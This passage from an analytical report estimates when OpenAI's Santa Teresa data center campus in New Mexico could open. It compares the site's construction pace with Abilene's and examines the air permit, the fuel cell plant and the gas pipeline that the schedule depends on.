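Santa Teresa is behind where Abilene was at the same stage. Cleanview reports that Crusoe finished Abilene's first building shell six months after it began clearing land, and opened the first 200 megawatts nine months after that. But Oracle says OpenAI's work was running there less than a year after groundbreaking. Cleanview and Oracle may be counting from different dates, or Oracle may mean the first few servers rather than the full 200 megawatts.

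If construction at Santa Teresa had matched Cleanview's timeline for Abilene, the first shell would have been finished by about the end of March 2026, and 200 megawatts would be in operation around the end of the year. But no building had a complete roof in late June, so the first shell was at least three months behind that pace.

Part of that gap comes from the design. Santa Teresa splits its load among four buildings, so each would draw 400 to 600 megawatts, compared with 150 at Abilene. A larger building takes longer to enclose but adds more computing when it opens. Abilene took about two years to get 600 megawatts running. Santa Teresa would match that pace if its first one or two buildings opened by autumn 2027.

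Power is the more important difference. Abilene has a grid connection as well as gas generators on site, so Crusoe did not depend on one new power plant. Shackelford County is a closer comparison, because its campus will also make its own electricity from gas. Its power supplier had an earlier permit for 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas replaced it on November 19 with one for the full 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). Under the smaller permit, the supplier could serve the first buildings while the state considered the rest. Project Jupiter's developers have no permit for any part of their plant.

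### The official dates and the independent estimates

Oracle has published few dates, so the official schedule comes mainly from Financial Times reporting. Pitcock plans to start hiring permanent staff in 2027, which fits an opening late that year or in 2028 at least as well as one before July.

Epoch AI also expects the campus to be complete at the end of 2028, but its estimate is weaker support for the official date than it seems. The group took the contractors' end date of December 31, 2027, and added a year based on how the site looked. It published the estimate in July, before the New Mexico Supreme Court canceled the September permit hearing and the developers asked for a further delay.

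Cleanview estimated in its spring profile that the first buildings were unlikely to open before mid-2027, but its separate listing, *Stargate Jupiter*, gives 2028 for the first building and a capacity of 613 megawatts. That capacity is 2.45 gigawatts divided by four and rounded, so it is not independent evidence of the building's size.

Epoch AI found that other large campuses take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, including some that had not yet done so. At the slow end of that range, Santa Teresa would get there in spring 2029. The permit application for the fuel cells gives the latest date of all, November 2029, for completing the whole power plant.

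### What has to happen first

The first building needs a shell, cooling and servers, and crews can work on those now. The power supply has to come in this order:

1. The state issues the air permit.
2. Yucca Growth Infrastructure and Bloom Energy build the first part of the fuel cell plant.
3. Gas reaches the site, by pipeline or by truck.
4. Bloom heats and tests the fuel cells, and Oracle tests the servers under load.
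5. OpenAI begins using the first building, while crews repeat the work for the other three.

The timing now depends on the air permit, because crews can't start on the power plant without it. Transwestern can build the gas pipeline during the wait, and trucks could bring enough gas for the first 100 to 200 megawatts. Fuel cells can also be installed quickly, as Bloom showed at Oracle's site in Utah.

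Oracle told the state in March that the last building would open about 18 months after the first. To finish by the end of 2028 on that schedule, it has to open the first building by the end of June 2027. The developers need the permit by the end of December 2026 if the first part of the power plant takes six months to build and test, or by the end of March 2027 if it takes three. In early December they had no date for the hearing that comes before a permit decision.

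If the state issues the permit in mid-2027, the first building would open in the last few months of that year and the last one in the first half of 2029. Oracle could make up some of the lost time by opening the later buildings closer together, since crews can finish them while the permit is pending. But it would then need fuel cells faster, from a factory that has other large customers. If the state issued the permit unusually fast, in January, the main cause of delay would be the pipeline, which is unlikely to carry gas before mid-April.

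Oracle wants the county to allow a connection to El Paso Electric, which could change the order because the utility's power would not depend on Yucca's permit. But the utility is small compared with the campus, so without new power plants of its own, it could probably supply only part of the power the campus needs.

A 2027 opening would at first give OpenAI only a small part of the campus's computing. If Oracle started with 100 to 200 megawatts from trucked gas, it could run about 33,000 to 67,000 Blackwell chips, at most a tenth of the 670,000 that 2 gigawatts could support. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that after the November elections, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expects in 2027. The article cites the threat of new restrictions on data centers in general, so it is weak evidence about Santa Teresa.
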